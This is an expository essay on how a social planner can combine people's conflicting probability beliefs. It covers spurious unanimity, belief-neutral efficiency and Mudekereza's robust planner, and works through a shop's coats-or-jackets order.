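One response is that the Pareto principle is too demanding. Mongin argued this in a 1997 paper that *Economics and Philosophy* published about two decades later. People may agree on a policy only because their disagreements about facts and goals cancel out, a problem he called spurious unanimity.

The best-known example comes from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004). Two men want to fight a duel, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. Utilities that fit the story, taken from slides by Billot, are 1 for winning, −5 for losing and 0 for not fighting. At 85%, each man expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10, so both prefer to fight. A man wants the duel only if he puts his chance of winning above five sixths, and the two men cannot both have a chance that high. A planner who weights the two men's utilities equally gets a total of −4 whoever wins. If the planner's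 belief lies between theirs, the duel looks worthwhile only if one man's utility has more than 97% of the weight.

Gilboa and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker condition. The planner must respect unanimous preferences only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the events that the choice depends on. The duel doesn't qualify. Under this condition, the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and the planner's probabilities are a weighted average of theirs.

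People can also agree on a probability for bad reasons. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. Ana has secretly looked behind the first door and found nothing, and Ben has secretly looked behind the second and found nothing. Each now thinks there is a 50% chance that the prize is behind the first or second door, and would pay 45 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it is. Under the weaker condition, the planner should buy the ticket, but together Ana and Ben know that the prize is behind the third door. Pivato and Tchouante call this complementary ignorance, a term from earlier work by Mongin and Pivato. Averaging the two beliefs also gives 50%. A geometric average, which multiplies the probabilities, takes the square root and rescales, puts all the probability on the third door. Pivato and Tchouante report that Dietrich derived averages of this kind in 2021, partly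 because they fit with Bayes' rule.

Pivato and Tchouante's larger objection is that one theorem should not settle both what society should believe, which is a question of evidence, and how much each person's welfare counts, which is a question of ethics. They derive Harsanyi's weighted sum from choices about which people almost have to agree, such as a bet on whether the sixth decimal of tomorrow's temperature is even. People with very different weather forecasts all put this chance close to 50%. The result does not restrict the planner's beliefs about anything else. A separate condition, for bets with two outcomes that everyone ranks the same way, limits those beliefs to averages of the individuals' beliefs but does not restrict the welfare weights.

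### Judging a policy by everyone's beliefs

A planner can sometimes reject a policy without deciding whose belief is right. In *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) call an allocation belief-neutral inefficient if it is inefficient under every weighted average of people's beliefs, and belief-neutral efficient if it is efficient under all of them.

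Brunnermeier and colleagues illustrate the problem in their slides with a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson about a pillow. Stiglitz was 90% sure it had natural filling, and Wilson was 90% sure the filling was artificial. They bet $100, but had to cut the pillow open to find out, and shared the $50 cost of replacing it. Each expected, by his own beliefs, to gain 90 − 10 − 25 = 55 dollars, but together they would lose $50 whatever was inside. The bet over the cake fails in the same way.

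The criterion often doesn't determine which choice is better. For instance, it doesn't determine whether to buy the 45-cent ticket on heads, which is a good purchase by one coin forecaster's beliefs and a bad one by the other's.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, suggest a different test for trades. The participants must all want the trade, and there must be a single belief, not necessarily one that any of them holds, under which they would all gain. This test allows trade based on different tastes, which cannot be mistaken, but rules out the duel and the pillow bet.

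### Mudekereza's planner

None of these conditions determines which belief the planner should use when several are permissible. Mudekereza tries to settle the choice for a planner who thinks that all of them may be wrong.

The planner starts with a set $Q$ of plausible models and evaluates a policy $f$ by

$$V(f\mid Q)=\min_p\Bigl\{E_p[u_0(f)]+\lambda\min_{q\in Q}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\Bigr\}.$$

Mudekereza describes this as a game against an adversary called Nature. After the planner chooses a policy, Nature picks the probabilities $p$ that make it turn out badly. Nature may go outside $Q$, but it then incurs a penalty, scaled by $\lambda$, that grows with the KL divergence from the nearest plausible model. A small $\lambda$ represents a strong fear of error, because Nature can move far from the plausible models with little penalty. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, Nature stays inside $Q$,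 and the criterion becomes worst-case choice over that set.

The individuals may also hold sets of beliefs. A person unambiguously prefers one policy to another if it has the higher expected utility under every belief in that person's set. Mudekereza's planner must respect such preferences when they are unanimous, but only for policies whose possible outcomes everyone values in the same way. This condition comes from *Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016). It excludes the duel because the two men want opposite outcomes. If there is at least one pair of outcomes that everyone ranks the same way, the condition again makes the planner's utility a weighted sum. It also limits $Q$ to beliefs that people hold and averages of them, but the planner can choose any closed, convex set of these.

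Mudekereza adds a rule for choosing $Q$. The planner calculates the value of the best policy for each permitted $Q$ and adopts the $Q$ that gives the highest value. The main theorem states that this $Q$ contains a single belief, which belongs to one of the individuals. The planner still combines people's interests, but that individual becomes what economists call a probability dictator.

### One order of coats or jackets

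Suppose Ana and Ben's shop must order either heavy coats or light jackets for the winter. Both owners care only about profit. The right order earns 10 and the wrong one earns nothing. Ana thinks there is a 20% chance of a cold winter and Ben thinks 70%. For a single belief $q$, the criterion has a simple form,

$$V(f\mid q)=-\lambda\log\sum_s q(s)\,e^{-u_0(f(s))/\lambda},$$

where $s$ runs over the possible states, here a cold and a mild winter. The table uses $\lambda=5$. Its last column shows what the better order would be worth to a planner who chose by the worst case within $Q$ and had no fear of errors beyond it.

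| Chance of cold in $Q$ | Jackets | Coats | Better order | Better order without the fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (Ana) | 5.88 | 0.95 | 5.88 | 8.0 |
| 70% (Ben) | 1.50 | 4.65 | 4.65 | 7.0 |
| 45% (even blend) | 3.23 | 2.46 | 3.23 | 5.5 |
| Everything from 20% to 70% | 1.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 | 3.0 |

The planner adopts Ana's belief and orders jackets, but doesn't necessarily trust her figure. If the planner starts from 20%, Nature raises the chance of a cold winter to about 65%. Average profit from jackets falls to 3.51, and adding the penalty of 2.37 gives a total of 5.88.

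The proof has two steps, both visible in the table. First, adding beliefs to $Q$ gives Nature more models it can use without a penalty, which cannot raise the value of a policy. A single belief therefore does at least as well as any larger set that contains it. Second, the probabilities enter the formula inside a negative logarithm, which is convex, so a policy's value under a blend of beliefs is at most the average of its values under those beliefs. For jackets, the blend gives 3.23, while the average of 5.88 and 1.50 is 3.69. At least one of the original beliefs must therefore do as well as the blend.

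Requiring the planner to include every average of people's beliefs in $Q$ doesn't help either. Mudekereza proves that, with this penalty, a policy has the same value as it would if $Q$ contained only the beliefs people actually hold. For either order, the worst belief between 20% and 70% is 20% or 70%.

Mudekereza connects the result to model hybridization aversion, an axiom from Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, who argue that a hybrid of two models "can only be less well motivated than either of them." For example, Ana's 20% might come from last year's pattern and Ben's 70% from a weather model, but no theory of winters predicts 45%, the average of the two.

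### When blending returns

Blending becomes possible under a stronger Pareto condition, which requires the planner to respect every unanimous and unambiguous preference, including preferences between policies whose outcomes people value differently. Mudekereza needs three further assumptions.

People's tastes must differ enough that, for each person, there are two outcomes between which only that person has a preference. Ana and Ben don't meet this condition if both care only about profit, so their beliefs can be blended in this way only if their interests diverge. When tastes do differ enough, the planner's beliefs must lie in the set of every person whose welfare has positive weight, so those sets must overlap.

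The last assumption concerns their shape. Each person $i$ has a reference model $q_i$ and accepts every model $q$ with

$$\mathrm{KL}(q_i\,\|\,q)\le\eta_i,$$

where a small $\eta_i$ means great confidence in $q_i$. (Mudekereza also allows some other measures of distance.) If the sets have exactly one belief in common, that belief is a weighted average of the reference models, and the planner has to use it.

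For the two winter forecasts, the sets touch at 45% if Ana's limit is 0.138 and Ben's is 0.127. If Ana is more confident and has a limit of 0.05, Ben's must be 0.263 for the sets to touch, which they do at about 34%, a blend with 71% of the weight on Ana. Mudekereza sees giving more weight to people with smaller sets as respecting their confidence, but it also gives more weight to anyone who understates their doubts.

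Ana's and Ben's ranges of belief touch at a single point only if the limits are exactly right. With slightly lower limits, they have no belief in common. If both limits are 0.15, they share every belief from about 43% to 46%. A planner who must use this whole range judges jackets as if the chance of cold were 46% and coats as if it were 43%. Each figure is a blend of 20% and 70%, but the weights depend on whether the planner is considering ordering jackets or coats. Mudekereza attributes the conflict between robustness and blending to the way the weights depend on the policy.

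### Which assumptions do the work

The planner chooses a single belief even without fearing error. In the last column of the table, the planner has no fear of errors outside $Q$, yet Ana's belief still ranks first and the blend still ranks below both owners' beliefs. Expected profit under a blend is an average of expected profits under the original beliefs, so no blend can give a higher expected profit than the better of them. This result depends on the planner adopting the belief that gives the highest expected profit.

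That rule is the easiest part to reject, because it lets payoffs determine beliefs about facts. If the profit from jackets in a mild winter dropped from 10 to 6, the value of jackets under Ana's belief would fall to 4.09. Coats under Ben's belief would still be worth 4.65, so the planner would switch from Ana's 20% chance of cold to Ben's 70% without learning anything about the weather. Someone who separates evidence from ethics, as Pivato and Tchouante do, would not accept this. The planner is also cautious about each belief but picks the most encouraging one, which is an odd way to guard against distorted beliefs.

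The 2025 version also has a technical gap. It lets the planner choose any assignment of outcomes to states, including one that delivers the best outcome in every state. If a best outcome exists, the planner can expect the same welfare under every $Q$, and the rule gives no reason to prefer one individual's belief to a blend. The proof shows only that some individual's belief does at least as well as any alternative. The choice of belief matters when the available policies are limited and risky, as in the shop. In the abstract of the February 2026 revision, now called *Robust Aggregation of Preferences*, Mudekereza states that the impossibility holds "under several desiderata".

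The aversion to hybrids can also be challenged, because a blend with no theory behind it may still predict better than the models it combines, which is the reason for stacking. Other economists preserve the disagreement instead of choosing one view. In *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016), society holds a set of beliefs made up only of weighted averages of the individuals' beliefs. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) examines a planner who must also conclude that one option is not better than another whenever every individual does. When people have the same tastes, every combination of their beliefs must then contribute to the planner's set.

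Bayes' rule also tends to end up with one person's model, but it uses the data to get there. Suppose 60% of winters are cold, each independent of the others. Ben's 70% predicts them better than Ana's 20%, and the log odds move towards him by about 0.36 per winter on average, enough to give him 99% of the weight after about 13 winters. If neither changed their forecast, Mudekereza's planner would keep using Ana's, because the rule compares the payoff expected under each belief and ignores how well the beliefs have predicted. The planner would order jackets every year and earn 4 on average, when coats would earn 6. Neither method settles on the blend with 20% of the weight on Ana, which gives exactly 60%. Lanzani (2023), in *Essays in Economic Theory*, lets the fear of misspecification fade when a model explains past observations well. How much caution remains in the long run depends on how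 quickly unexplained observations make the decision-maker dissatisfied with the model.
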